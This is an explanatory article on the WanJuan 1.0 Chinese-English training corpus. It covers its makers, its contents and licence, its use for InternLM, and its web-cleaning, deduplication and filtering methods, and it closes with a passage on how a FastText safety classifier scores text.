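# Conghui He and WanJuan 1.0, an open Chinese-English training corpus

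## Who made WanJuan 1.0, and how was it used to train InternLM?

WanJuan 1.0 is an open collection of more than 2 terabytes of Chinese and English text, illustrated articles and television video for training large AI models. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, released it in August 2023. The name means "ten thousand scrolls". He, Jin and colleagues (2023) state in a short technical report, *WanJuan*, that the laboratory used the corpus to train InternLM, its family of language models.

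A pretraining corpus is the large body of data a model first learns from, before its developers tune it to follow instructions. Developers measure the text in tokens, the units a language model reads. A token is usually a word, part of a word, or one or two Chinese characters. Most of the text comes from the web, and the usual starting point is Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. Much of that archive is junk, so developers filter it with hand-written rules and then with classifiers, which are models that assign a text to a category, such as pornographic or not.

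He and his eight co-authors say they released the corpus because developers of the leading models often kept the details of their training data confidential and open data was scarce, which held other researchers back. The laboratory's InternLM Team had already made a similar complaint in *InternLM* (2023), objecting that OpenAI and Google were disclosing few details about their models. The team described its own training data in one small table and a few paragraphs. A year later, the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), which covers the next generation of the model, called data quality the most crucial factor in pretraining and remarked that earlier reports had seldom covered data processing.

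Conghui He and colleagues list several open corpora that existed in 2023, including C4 and the Pile for text and LAION-5B for captioned images. C4 and the Pile are almost entirely English, whereas more than half of WanJuan's text, by size, is Chinese.

### Conghui He and OpenDataLab

Conghui He worked on supercomputing before he turned to training data. According to his CV of March 2024, he wrote his doctoral thesis at Tsinghua University on simulating earthquakes with the ten million cores of Sunway TaihuLight, then the fastest supercomputer in the world. The team behind the simulation won the 2017 Gordon Bell Prize, the top award for applications of high-performance computing. He then started Plato at WeChat, Tencent's messaging service. Plato cut the time needed to process WeChat's huge graph of social connections from days to minutes. In 2019 he joined SenseTime, a Chinese AI company,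 and in 2021 he also took a joint post at Shanghai AI Laboratory. There he designed OpenDataLab, the laboratory's open data platform, and he leads the team of the same name.

At the laboratory, Conghui He led the group of more than 30 researchers and engineers who collected and cleaned InternLM's training data, put it into standard formats and balanced the mix. In his CV, he reports over 140,000 downloads of WanJuan and calls it China's most downloaded open dataset for large models. He also reports about 40,000 developers using the platform, so the download figure probably includes repeat downloads or separate files, and it doesn't measure how many people downloaded the data or how many models were trained on it.

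OpenDataLab's *Faculty & Researchers* lists Conghui He as a Young Scientist and project investigator at the laboratory. His main project now is MinerU, an open-source program that converts PDFs and other documents into text that models can learn from. His team also prepares the data for InternLM and for InternVL, the laboratory's family of models that handle both images and text. In *About Me*, his homepage as copied by a third-party site in 2026, he says the team reduced 100 petabytes of raw data to 70 trillion tokens.

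He argues there that "the real bottleneck isn't algorithms or compute — it's data." He says most of what people have written over the centuries is in PDFs and scans that models cannot take in, and that improving the data now brings a better return than adding chips. As an example, he compares Grok 3, which used 200,000 graphics processors for what he says was a 10 percent gain, with DeepSeek-R1, which reached comparable results at a fraction of the cost through reinforcement learning and data distillation. The example doesn't fully support his point, since reinforcement learning is an algorithm and R1's results are at least as much evidence for better algorithms as for better data. He takes no position on AI safety on his homepage or in his CV.

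### The release and the corpus alliance

WanJuan 1.0 was reportedly released on 14 August 2023. The date is second-hand, from SourcePulse's *WanJuan1.0*, a summary of the project's GitHub page, but it fits with the paper's appearance the same month. SourcePulse also lists a security upgrade and further cleaning on 20 October 2023. If that is right, anyone who downloads the corpus today gets a different version from the one the paper describes, and the paper's document counts may no longer match the files.

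An alliance for this kind of training data began in Shanghai less than six weeks before WanJuan 1.0 was released. It was launched on 6 July 2023 at the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, according to the Shanghai Information Office's *AIGC and robots take spotlight as WAIC 2023 opens in Shanghai* (2023). China Daily (2023) calls it the Large Model Corpus Data Alliance and lists it among several new bodies expected to help the city build up its AI industry. Chen, in *Strengthening Corpus Development for the Healthy Growth of Artificial Intelligence*, names Shanghai AI Laboratory, People's Daily Online and the National Center for Meteorology among the initiators.

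The alliance's role in WanJuan is less clear. Conghui He writes that the alliance designated OpenDataLab, where the laboratory published the corpus, as its official open-source data platform, but he and his co-authors do not mention the alliance in the paper. They took the video from two state broadcasters, China Media Group and Shanghai Media Group, and name the web as the main source of the rest. The laboratory helped to found the alliance and ran its platform, and WanJuan came out within weeks, so a connection is likely, but the paper contains no evidence that members supplied any of the text.

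### The model

InternLM was made public before the corpus, since the WanJuan paper cites the report on the model. The *InternLM* report describes a single model with 104 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The laboratory and SenseTime developed it with the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and trained it on 1,604.9 billion tokens. Three quarters of these (1,205.3 billion) were web text. Code made up 122.2 billion, encyclopedias 78.2 billion, books 72.7 billion, academic papers 52.7 billion and other material 73.8 billion.

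The team names no dataset behind any of these figures, WanJuan included, but it does outline how it cleaned the data. It sorted documents by language, removed bad ones by rule, used a small language model trained on exemplary text to pick out good ones, and then removed duplicates. Conghui He's group cleaned WanJuan in a broadly similar way, as one would expect if the same people did both jobs. The model's developers also trained it in phases, changing the mix of data from one phase to the next based on the earlier phases and on what they call side-track experiments.

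InternLM's developers tested it mainly on exams written for people. MMLU covers 57 subjects, mostly from US exams. AGIEval draws on Chinese and American entrance and professional exams, C-Eval has nearly 14,000 questions in Chinese, and GAOKAO-Bench comes from China's college entrance exam. The open models in the comparison were LLaMA-65B, from Meta, and GLM-130B, a Chinese-English model from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

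| Benchmark (score out of 100) | InternLM 104B | LLaMA-65B | GLM-130B | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.2 | 63.5 | 44.8 | 67.3 | 86.4 |
| AGIEval | 49.2 | 34.0 | 34.2 | 42.9 | 56.4 |
| C-Eval | 62.7 | 38.8 | 40.3 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| GAOKAO-Bench | 65.6 | 19.0 | 22.4 | 51.3 | not reported |

These were strong results for 2023, but InternLM was clearly weak in mathematics. It scored 4.5 on AGIEval's competition problems, while ChatGPT scored 26.4. The team also ran CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite. A higher score means more bias. InternLM averaged 65.4, LLaMA-65B 66.6 and GPT-3 67.2. Since He and colleagues say they filtered bias out of WanJuan, one might have hoped for a larger gap between InternLM and the other two models.

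### How much of the training text could WanJuan have supplied?

The WanJuan paper gives the size of the text in gigabytes, not tokens, so comparing it with InternLM's total requires a conversion. The estimate that follows is rough.

The English text takes up 434.7 gigabytes, or about 109 billion tokens at roughly 4 bytes per token, a common rule of thumb for English. The Chinese portions total about 584 gigabytes. A Chinese character normally takes 3 bytes in UTF-8, the standard encoding, so they contain about 195 billion characters. That is 195 billion tokens if every character is one token, or about 117 billion if the model's vocabulary has many entries for common words and a token covers one and two-thirds characters on average. The English and Chinese text together come to very roughly 225 to 305 billion tokens.

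WanJuan 3.0, a later corpus from the same team, allows a rough check. OpenDataLab says this 2025 release, in Thai, Russian, Arabic, Korean and Vietnamese, has over 1.2 terabytes of data and 300 billion tokens, or about 4 bytes per token. At that ratio, the text of WanJuan 1.0 would be about 255 billion tokens.

The range is 14 to 19 percent of InternLM's 1,604.9 billion training tokens, assuming the developers used all of the released text exactly once, which neither team states. On that assumption, most of the training data must have come from elsewhere, and the laboratory has not published it under the WanJuan 1.0 name.

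The estimate also assumes that the gigabytes refer to uncompressed text. The 383 million English documents average about 1,135 bytes each, or some 200 words. But He and colleagues write that they removed documents with fewer than three paragraphs longer than 200 words, so every remaining document should have more than 600 words. Compressed files could explain part of the mismatch, and would make the true token count two or three times higher. But even threefold compression would raise the average only to about 600 words, and the average should be well above the minimum. More likely, the team applied a milder rule than the one it described.

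### Did WanJuan make InternLM better?

Conghui He and his co-authors write that their data significantly improved the trained model's knowledge, logical reasoning and ability to generalise, and that InternLM did markedly better than models of a similar scale. He repeats the first claim in his CV, but gives no figures for it in either the paper or the CV.

It is unclear which InternLM model the WanJuan paper means. The paper cites the report on the 104-billion-parameter model, whose open rivals were either much smaller or somewhat larger. The laboratory had also published a 7-billion-parameter model, and InternLM's page for the chat version reports tests of five kinds of ability with OpenCompass, an open-source evaluation tool. Those tests sound closer to the "multi-dimensional evaluations" in the WanJuan abstract. The developers say they trained this smaller model on trillions of tokens.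 If the total was two trillion, WanJuan's text would equal between 11 and 15 percent of it.

Whichever model was tested, beating LLaMA or GLM cannot show what WanJuan contributed. InternLM differs from both in its number of parameters, training schedule and the large majority of its training text. Its developers also tuned it on about 5 million prompts and responses, and then with human feedback. Any of these differences, alone or together, could account for a gap of several points.

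To isolate WanJuan's effect, one would train two copies of the same model for the same number of tokens, one on a mix that includes WanJuan and the other on a mix that replaces it with an equal amount of different text, such as another open corpus or barely filtered Common Crawl. With everything else equal, a difference in scores beyond the usual variation between runs would come from the corpus. Small models are enough for a first answer and are cheaper to train. The side-track experiments of InternLM's developers may have included something like this, but they published no results from them, and the WanJuan paper reports no comparison of runs with and without the corpus.

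InternLM's lead over LLaMA-65B is 3.7 points on MMLU and 23.9 on C-Eval. The lead is probably larger on C-Eval, which consists of Chinese exams, because InternLM was trained on a large amount of Chinese text. The scores don't show that WanJuan's cleaning helped, or that another Chinese corpus of the same size would have done worse. GLM-130B was also trained on Chinese text and scored only 40.3 on C-Eval, so the amount of text, its quality or the later tuning must matter too, but the published scores don't show which.

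Part of InternLM's lead may come from test questions, or close copies of them, in its training text, which would have let it reproduce memorized answers. WanJuan includes about 4 million documents of Chinese exam questions, and InternLM did best against its rivals on Chinese exams. Neither the InternLM Team nor He and colleagues describe a check for such overlap.

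## What does the corpus contain, and on what terms was it released?

WanJuan 1.0 has three parts: plain text, illustrated articles that keep text and images in their original order (interleaved image-text documents), and television video. Exam questions make up less than half a percent of the text by size. Conghui He and colleagues report the counts and sizes below, and the shares and averages are calculated from them.

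| Part | Files or documents | Size (GB) | Share of all bytes | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 624 million | 1,019.7 | 48% | 1.6 KB |
| Illustrated articles | over 22 million | 201.1, without images | 9% | 9 KB |
| Video | about 1,000 | 916.7 | 43% | 0.9 GB |

Video takes up almost as much disk space as text, so at most 1.2 of the advertised 2 terabytes can be used to train a text-only model.

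### Text

Conghui He and colleagues divide the text into eight sources, seven of them Chinese. The English web pages come from Common Crawl. At least some of the Chinese web pages probably do too, because the team describes sorting pages from that archive into Chinese and English.

| Source | Documents | Size (GB) | Share of documents | Share of bytes | Average document (KB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
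| English web | 383 million | 434.7 | 61.4% | 42.6% | 1.1 |
| Chinese web | 220 million | 505.1 | 35.3% | 49.5% | 2.3 |
| Chinese law | 8 million | 35.3 | 1.3% | 3.5% | 4.4 |
| Chinese news | 7 million | 20.0 | 1.1% | 2.0% | 2.9 |
| Chinese exams | 4 million | 4.3 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1.1 |
| Chinese patents | 1 million | 17.2 | 0.2% | 1.7% | 11 to 18 |
| Chinese textbooks | 454,000 | 2.2 | 0.07% | 0.2% | 4.8 |
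| Chinese Wikipedia | 92,000 | 0.1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | about 1 |

He and colleagues weight their sources by number of documents, which gives English web pages 61.4 percent of the text. By size, the share is about 43 percent, because the average English page takes up 1.1 KB and the average Chinese page 2.3 KB. Comparing sizes is also skewed, since a Chinese character takes three bytes and an English letter one, so 2.3 KB holds only about 765 Chinese characters. Tokens are the measure that matters for training, and English would supply 36 to 48 percent of them by the same rough conversion used in the comparison with InternLM's training data.

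*Datasets for Large Language Models* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) lists the text part as a Chinese-only corpus, which is wrong by any of these measures. It also gives the text's size as 1,094 GB, while the WanJuan paper gives 1,019.7 GB. The difference is probably due to units. A gigabyte can mean a billion bytes or, in the binary convention that many computers use, about 1.074 billion, and 1,019.7 binary gigabytes equal about 1,095 decimal ones. If He and colleagues used binary gigabytes, the averages here are about 7 percent too low, as is any token estimate based on the corpus's size, but the shares do not change.

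Web pages make up 92 percent of the text by size. The paper's English example is a two-sentence restaurant review. In the Chinese example, an editor at Dongao, an exam-preparation company, has tidied up and reposted a notice that Jiangsu province has postponed the 2021 accountancy exam.

The other six sources are small but more specialised. The exam example is a true-or-false question on whether all living things consist of cells, and the patent example is for a traffic system that lengthens the green light when many children are waiting to cross. He and colleagues do not explain what the 8 million legal documents are. China has far fewer statutes than that, so most are probably court judgments. The textbooks are split into pieces, since a 4.8 KB document holds about 1,600 characters, a few pages at most.

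The paper mentions books as a source alongside textbooks, but its table has no row for books in general, computer code, or academic papers. InternLM's developers used large amounts of code and academic papers, nearly all of which must have come from outside the corpus.

### Illustrated articles

He and colleagues switch to weighting by size for the illustrated articles. The shares by document below are approximate because the paper rounds the larger counts to the nearest million.

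| Source | Documents | Size (GB) | Share of size | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese self-media | 10 million | 107.4 | 53.4% | 46% |
| English Wikipedia | 9 million | 75.8 | 37.7% | 41% |
| Chinese "authoritative media" | 2 million | 10.7 | 5.3% | 9% |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 882,000 | 7.2 | 3.6% | 4% |

They write that this material comes from "official sources" and is therefore of high quality, but in their own table only the articles from authoritative media, 5.3 percent of the material by size, are official in the ordinary sense. Self-media articles, which individual account holders publish on Chinese platforms independently of any news organisation, make up 53.4 percent, and Wikipedia, which volunteers write, makes up another 41 percent. The team may have meant that it took the articles directly from the sites that published them and not from a general crawl, but that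 wouldn't make the writing any better.

All the self-media articles, which make up more than half of this part of the corpus, come from a single site that the paper does not name. The articles carry whatever slant the site's users and rules have. Without the site's name, nobody can check its terms of use.

English Wikipedia had fewer than 7 million articles in 2023, so the 9 million documents listed for it must include other kinds of pages or repeats. Chinese Wikipedia appears both here and in the plain text, and He and colleagues don't say whether the two sets overlap.

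One of their examples is English Wikipedia's article on giant puppets, which includes a photograph. The corpus contains the article's text and a link to the photograph. Developers have to download the images themselves, and SourcePulse reports that the project provides scripts for this. Links break as sites move or delete pictures, so a team downloading the images today will probably get fewer than a team did in 2023. If the self-media site changed its web addresses or blocked automated downloads, up to 10 million articles could lose their pictures at once.

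### Video

He and colleagues print the record of one video clip, a news item on Yao Ming's election to the Basketball Hall of Fame. CCTV-4, China Media Group's international Chinese-language channel, is the source, and the clip dates from April 2016. It lasts 2 minutes 47 seconds and takes up 156 MB. If the other files have the same picture quality, the video part totals 270 to 290 hours, depending on whether the gigabytes are decimal or binary, or about 16 minutes per file. That is small for video, since OpenDataLab reports more than 16,000 hours, after cleaning, in WanJuan 3.0.

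The record lists the clip's title, channel, series, date and subject, plus the keyword "Yao Ming". It has no transcript and no description of what is on screen. Conghui He and colleagues suggest using the videos for captioning and for answering questions about footage, but if the other records are like this one, a developer would first have to write or generate the captions.

### What does the licence cover?

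Conghui He and colleagues do not state a licence in their paper. Liu and colleagues list the text under CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence, as does a Chinese survey, *Training Data for Large Language Model* (2024). SourcePulse reports the same licence for the whole corpus. Under CC BY 4.0, anyone may copy, share and adapt the material, including for profit, if they credit the author, link to the licence and note any changes. They must not add legal terms or technical locks that stop others from doing what the licence allows.

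These terms, as written, make WanJuan one of the less restricted Chinese corpora. *Training Data for Large Language Model* lists two others, WuDaoCorpora and CCI, under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use and the sharing of modified versions, and only part of WuDaoCorpora is open.

But the laboratory can license only the rights it holds. Under copyright law in China and most other countries, someone who compiles a collection can own rights in the selection and arrangement, while the rights in each article, photograph and broadcast stay with their existing owners. CC BY 4.0 covers only rights that the licensor has authority to license, and it comes with no warranty that the material is free of other people's claims. The writer of a self-media article has usually agreed to the platform's terms but has probably never heard of the laboratory. A company that trains a model on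 the article has the laboratory's permission but not the writer's. Whether it needs the writer's permission depends on the country.

Liu and colleagues note that anyone who builds a corpus out of other corpora must also follow the licences of the originals. The clearest case in WanJuan is Wikipedia, whose share-alike licence requires anyone who adapts an article and passes it on to use the same licence or a compatible one. CC BY 4.0 has no such requirement, so a developer who relied on it alone could republish adapted Wikipedia text on terms that its writers never agreed to. SourcePulse warns that some subsets of WanJuan may have separate agreements, which users have to check for themselves. Those agreements may well cover Wikipedia, but SourcePulse doesn't list the subsets. The Stack, a large corpus of program code, has a simpler arrangement, in which the code stays under its original licences.

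The legal risk varies across the corpus. Statutes and court judgments are the safest, because Chinese law excludes them from copyright. The laboratory distributes only links to the images, so the developer makes the copy. The video carries the most risk, because the laboratory distributes the broadcasters' programmes as files. The Yao Ming record looks like an entry from a broadcaster's archive, with an internal file name and a creation date, so the two media groups probably supplied the footage knowingly, perhaps through the corpus alliance. But He and colleagues mention no permission from either group, and supplying footage for training is very different from letting anyone re-edit and sell it. A sports report may also contain pictures that the broadcaster licensed from a league or an agency.

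SourcePulse gives an email address for infringement claims. OpenDataLab's *WanJuan 2.0 (WanJuan-CC)*, the project page for the same team's 2024 English web corpus, outlines the process for that corpus. The complainant describes the infringement and proves ownership, and the team begins an investigation within three working days and may take the data down. WanJuan 1.0 probably follows the same procedure, which helps only people who find out that their work is among some 646 million documents and doesn't affect copies already downloaded.

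### What changed in October 2023?

Only SourcePulse reports the "security upgrade" and further cleaning of 20 October 2023, and it gives no details. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, so the upgrade was more likely another round of removing harmful or sensitive material than a software fix.

Two other sources give lower figures than the paper. SourcePulse puts the illustrated articles at over 140 GB, compared with 201.1 GB in the paper. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) puts the text at more than 500 million documents, compared with 624 million. The October cleaning could explain both differences, but both lower figures could also come from a count the team made before it finished the paper, and "more than 500 million" is consistent with 624 million. Liu and colleagues published their figure of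 1,094 GB four months after the revision. It matches the paper, which suggests that the text hardly shrank, unless they copied an older figure.

Anyone with a current copy of the text could settle this by counting lines, because the files have one record per line. Until then, researchers who publish results based on WanJuan 1.0 should say when they downloaded it.

### Can the data still be downloaded?

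The text is probably still available. OpenDataLab's *Resources & Platforms* lists the corpus, with an access link, under its full Chinese name, Shusheng Wanjuan. Zhang and colleagues sampled the public text for an audit of Chinese corpora that they published in August 2026. But they used at most 0.53 percent of it, taking documents in order from the start of the corpus, so their work doesn't show that every file is still available. They may also have used an older copy.

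The one other outside use they mention was in 2024, when the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence trained a half-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens to compare its own corpus, CCI3-HQ, with others including WanJuan.

There is less evidence for the illustrated articles and the video, since both of these teams worked with text. OpenDataLab now promotes WanJuan 3.0 on its Hugging Face profile and doesn't mention the first version there. When SourcePulse summarised the project's GitHub page, the page had last been changed a year earlier.

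## How were the web pages cleaned and duplicates removed?

Conghui He and colleagues turned raw web pages into training text in six steps. They extracted the text, sorted it by language, dropped bad documents, tidied the paragraphs of the rest, deleted near-duplicates and then ran classifiers over what was left. The paper describes all six steps in about a page, and only for web pages from Common Crawl. It doesn't explain how the team cleaned the patents, legal documents, textbooks and exam questions. The exam questions must have been treated differently, since the paper's example is a single sentence and the rules for web pages require at least three.

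### From archive file to paragraphs

Common Crawl distributes its pages in WARC files, archives that store each page's HTML code as the crawler received it. Extraction means finding the article inside that code and leaving out the menus, scripts and footers. Conghui He and colleagues don't name their extraction tool. The laboratory's later pipeline, described in the *InternLM2 Technical Report*, uses Trafilatura, an open-source program that finds the main text with hand-written rules. The team may well have used it in 2023 too.

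The team then used pycld2, a language detector, to separate Chinese from English and processed the two languages differently, though the paper doesn't explain how. Separate processing matters because most of the rules count words, and Chinese is written without spaces between words. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), for example, sets a minimum average of 5 words per segment for most languages but 10 characters for Chinese. *Chinese Tiny LLM* (2024), which describes a small Chinese model, notes that existing rules are mainly meant for English and sets its own limits based on samples of documents.

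Conghui He and colleagues give few reasons for their rules, so the right-hand column below is mostly inference. Stopwords are very common words such as "the" and "of".

| What the team deleted | What the rule probably catches |
|---|---|
| Documents with an abnormal average word length | Code, web addresses, text that has lost its spaces |
| Documents of an abnormal length | Stubs and data dumps |
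| Documents whose most frequent word is not alphabetic, or is too frequent | Tables of numbers, keyword spam |
| Documents with fewer than three sentences or three paragraphs | Captions, error messages, login pages |
| Documents with fewer than two stopwords | Lists of tags or product names |
| Paragraphs containing words like "JavaScript" | Notices asking the reader to switch on JavaScript |
| Paragraphs "outside of punctuation marks" | Buttons, headings and menu items |
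| Paragraphs of more than 1,000 words | Text that has lost its line breaks |

The phrase "outside of punctuation marks" is unclear. It may refer to a version of a C4 rule that, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), drops every line that doesn't end in a full stop or similar mark. The JavaScript rule was also common at the time, but it removes every paragraph that mentions JavaScript by name, even from a tutorial on the language.

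### A rule that does not fit the data

One rule removes documents with fewer than three paragraphs longer than 200 words. An English document that passes should therefore be at least 3.5 KB, but the average is about 1.1 KB, a discrepancy that still needs explaining.

The paper's table of text sources exists in two versions, with the same document counts but different sizes. English web text is 434.7 GB in the first and 542.5 GB in the second, which raises the average English web document slightly, to 1.4 KB, and the English web share of the text from 43 percent to almost half. The second version's total is 1,094 GB, the figure Liu and colleagues give. Units therefore don't explain the gap between their figure and the first version's total of 1,019.7 GB, especially as some rows went up and others down.

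The documents may be short because the team counted characters, not words. Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020), in *mT5*, built a corpus in 101 languages and required each page to have "at least three lines of text with 200 or more characters". This rule replaced C4's punctuation rule, since many languages don't use English punctuation marks. *MADLAD-400* (2023), another multilingual corpus, has the same rule. Three lines of 200 characters take up about 600 bytes in English, which is compatible with an average of 1.1 KB. In Chinese they take up 1.8 KB, and WanJuan's Chinese web pages average 2.1 to 2.3 KB, so the average would be oddly close to the minimum.

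The rule could also be a misprint, because any document with three long paragraphs already meets the requirement of at least three paragraphs, which makes that requirement pointless. The other possibility is that the files were compressed, but even threefold compression would only raise the average to about the minimum.

None of these explains the English sample in the paper, "We loved it! The service and food are excellent!!!" It has nine words, 50 characters, two sentences and one paragraph, so it fails the rules whichever unit they use. Conghui He and colleagues may have taken it from the data before filtering, or cut it from a longer page. Plotting the lengths of the English paragraphs in the files could show whether there is a cut-off at 200 words or 200 characters.

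### How MinHash finds near-duplicates

Web crawls contain many duplicates, such as reposted news articles and pages fetched more than once. Conghui He and colleagues split the text into tokens and compared documents by their n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. They used MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing (LSH), a standard method for finding duplicates, and deleted content with a similarity above 0.8. *LSHBloom* (2024) lists GPT-3, Llama 3 and the Pile among the models and corpora whose developers used MinHash.

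The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct n-grams that two documents share divided by the number of distinct n-grams found in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose two documents have 100 distinct n-grams each. If they share 90, they have 110 distinct n-grams between them and a similarity of 90/110 = 0.82, so the team deletes one. If they share 88, their similarity is 88/112 = 0.79, and the team keeps both.

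That is a fairly strict test of sameness. If n is 5 and the tokens are words, changing one word in the middle of a text changes five n-grams. If a copy of a 104-word notice has two scattered words changed, it still shares 90 of its 100 n-grams and is removed. With three words changed, it shares 85, scores 0.74 and is kept. Even an exact copy can be kept if the site that reposts it adds enough of its own text. For example, 100 shared n-grams plus 30 new ones give 100/130 = 0.77. The method also does not compare meaning, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that it can miss paraphrases, translations and short questions inside long documents.

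WanJuan's 383 million English web documents form about 73 quadrillion pairs, too many to compare one by one. MinHash first shortens each document to a signature. A hash function turns every n-gram into an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest. It repeats this with many hash functions, often 128, and the list of smallest numbers is the signature. For any two documents, every n-gram found in either one is equally likely to get the smallest number, and the two minimums match only if both documents contain that n-gram. The chance of a match therefore equals the Jaccard similarity. With 128 numbers, the fraction that match usually gives the similarity to within about 0.07, so an estimate alone can easily put a pair with a true similarity of 0.79 or 0.82 on the wrong side of the cutoff.

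LSH then saves the program from comparing all the signatures. It cuts each signature into b bands of r numbers and puts documents with an identical band into the same bucket. Only documents that share a bucket become candidates for a closer check. If two documents have similarity s, a given band matches completely with probability s^r, and the chance that at least one band matches is

1 − (1 − s^r)^b

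*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses 14 bands of 8. A pair with a similarity of 0.8 then has a 92 percent chance of becoming a candidate, and a pair at 0.5 has a 5 percent chance. *MAP-Neo* (2024), the report on a Chinese-English model, uses 9 bands of 13, and *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) uses 450 bands of 20. All three give 0.8 as their threshold, but the formula yields very different results for them:

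| Setting | Similarity 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 bands of 8 | 5% | 56% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 9 bands of 13 | 0.1% | 8% | 40% | 93% |
| 450 bands of 20 | 0.04% | 30% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

Conghui He and colleagues don't report b or r. Depending on the values they chose, they could have caught almost all pairs just above the threshold or missed more than half. Missed pairs matter less for a page with many copies, since each copy has several chances to match another.

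They don't report how much they deleted at this stage either. It may have been most of the data, since in *WanJuan-CC* Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2024) removed 90.2 percent of their English documents as duplicates.

### Machine-generated text and advertising

Well-written advertisements pass all the rules, and so does generated filler with normal words and punctuation. Conghui He and colleagues therefore trained quality classifiers to find advertising and automatically generated random text, with separate models for Chinese and English. They say their safety models used FastText, a simple, fast text classifier, but don't say whether the quality models did too. They also don't give the training examples, the error rates or the score at which they discarded a document.

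The same group described its quality classifiers more fully about six months later. Jin and colleagues had people label whether each page was advertising and whether it was fluent, judging fluency by consistency, noise, information value and grammar. They then trained BERT, a small language model often used for classification, on these labels. WanJuan 1.0's classifiers may have been simpler.

Zhang and colleagues provide some outside evidence of how well the cleaning worked. They counted "anomalous phrases", such as fragments that make no sense on their own, among tokens of at least three Chinese characters. These made up 0.33 percent of such tokens in WanJuan's Chinese text and 1.37 percent in a 2023 snapshot of Chinese Common Crawl. WanJuan is clearly cleaner, but its Chinese text also includes news, law and textbooks, which had less junk before any filtering, so the classifiers account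 for only part of the difference.

### Illustrated articles and video

For the illustrated articles, the team wrote separate parsing rules for each site to remove advertisements, comments, publishers' names and repost notices. This is practical with a handful of sites and gives cleaner text than a general tool, because the programmer can see where each site puts such material. The team then deduplicated the articles by similarity but did not state a threshold.

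WanJuan 1.0 includes only the paragraphs of text and the image at the head of each Wikipedia article, with the image placed after the first paragraph. It leaves out references, lists and complex tables. Wikipedia articles make up about 45 percent of the illustrated documents and have at most one picture each, so a model can learn little from them about how text refers to a series of images.

The self-media articles keep their images. The team dropped articles with more than 15 images and articles with fewer than two text characters per image, which left 55 percent. Conghui He and colleagues say they wanted to make sure every image had a valid description, but the second limit is far too weak for that. An article with 15 images needs only 30 characters of text, about one short Chinese sentence. Few articles can have failed this test, so nearly all the dropped articles must have had more than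 15 images, unless the printed ratio is wrong.

The video didn't go through this cleaning. Conghui He and colleagues considered it high quality because it came from the two broadcasters, and they concentrated on the text and the illustrated articles.

### What would another team need to repeat the work?

| Step | In the paper | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | WARC files as the starting point | The tool, and which Common Crawl snapshots |
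| Language detection | pycld2 | The confidence required, and how the treatment of Chinese differed |
| Rules | The kinds of rule and some minimums | Limits on word length, document length and word frequency; stopword lists |
| Deduplication | MinHash-LSH, n-grams, 0.8 | The value of n, the number of hash functions, the bands, which copy stays |
| Quality classifiers | Random text and advertising as targets | Model type, training data, cut-off scores, error rates |
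| Illustrated articles | The two image limits | The sites' names, the parsing rules, the similarity threshold |

The paper also includes no code and, apart from the 55 percent, no count of what any step removed. Another team could build something similar but couldn't check whether it matched. Later reports give some of the missing settings, but for later data. Jin and colleagues used 128 hash functions on 5-grams and kept the newest copy of each page. InternLM2's developers also used 128 hash functions on 5-grams, with a threshold of 0.7. He and colleagues report only one of these settings for 2023, a threshold of 0.8, which is different from InternLM2's, so the others may have differed too.

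### Extraction with a language model

Conghui He's team has since returned to the first step, extracting text from web pages. In *AICC*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025) argue that developers have neglected extraction in favor of filtering and deduplication, and that rule-based extraction tools often damage formulas, tables and program code. Their replacement, MinerU-HTML, splits a page into blocks and uses a language model with 0.6 billion parameters to label each block as main content or not. The model can only choose among existing blocks, so it cannot invent text. Running it on every page would take too much computation, so the team groups pages that come from the same template, runs the model on one page per group and turns its choices into rules for the others. They estimate that only 0.4 percent of Common Crawl's pages need the model.

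To measure the gain, Ma and colleagues extracted text from the same two Common Crawl snapshots with MinerU-HTML and with Trafilatura, filtered both sets identically, and trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on 62 billion tokens from each. The model trained on the MinerU-HTML text averaged 50.82 percent over 13 benchmarks and the other 49.74 percent, a modest gain of 1.08 percentage points. Nobody has published a controlled comparison of this kind for WanJuan 1.0.

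The extraction scores depend a lot on the test. On the team's own set of 7,887 annotated pages, MinerU-HTML scored 81.8 out of 100 for overlap with the text that people had marked, and Trafilatura scored 63.6. On a collection of older test sets from other groups, the scores were 80.0 and 78.3. Even with the new extractor, AICC still goes through hand-written quality rules and MinHash.

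## What did the safety filtering remove, and does such filtering work?

After deduplication, the WanJuan team ran classifiers to find harmful text, advertising and generated filler. Conghui He and colleagues name the kinds of harmful content they looked for but don't say how much they found. Experiments on other corpora suggest that filtering can keep a specific body of knowledge out of a model. The evidence is weaker for abusive and sexual text, the main target of WanJuan's filters.

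### How a FastText classifier scores a text

FastText is a free program from Facebook's research lab. To train a classifier with it, a developer supplies texts that people have already labelled, for example as pornographic or not. The program represents each word as a list of numbers and adjusts these numbers until they separate the two groups as well as possible. To score a new text, it averages the numbers for all the words and turns the result into a probability. With two categories, this amounts to giving each word a score s and averaging the scores of all N words:

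S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−S))

Here p is the estimated probability that the text is pornographic, and the developer deletes every text with p above a chosen cut-off. Suppose explicit words score 8, ordinary words score −1 and the cut-off is 0.5. A 50-word text with ten explicit words averages 0.8, which gives p = 0.69, so the developer deletes it. The same ten words give p = 0.48 in a 100-word text and 0.33 in a 300-word text, so the developer keeps both. An explicit passage can therefore pass the filter if it is part of a long, otherwise ordinary page.

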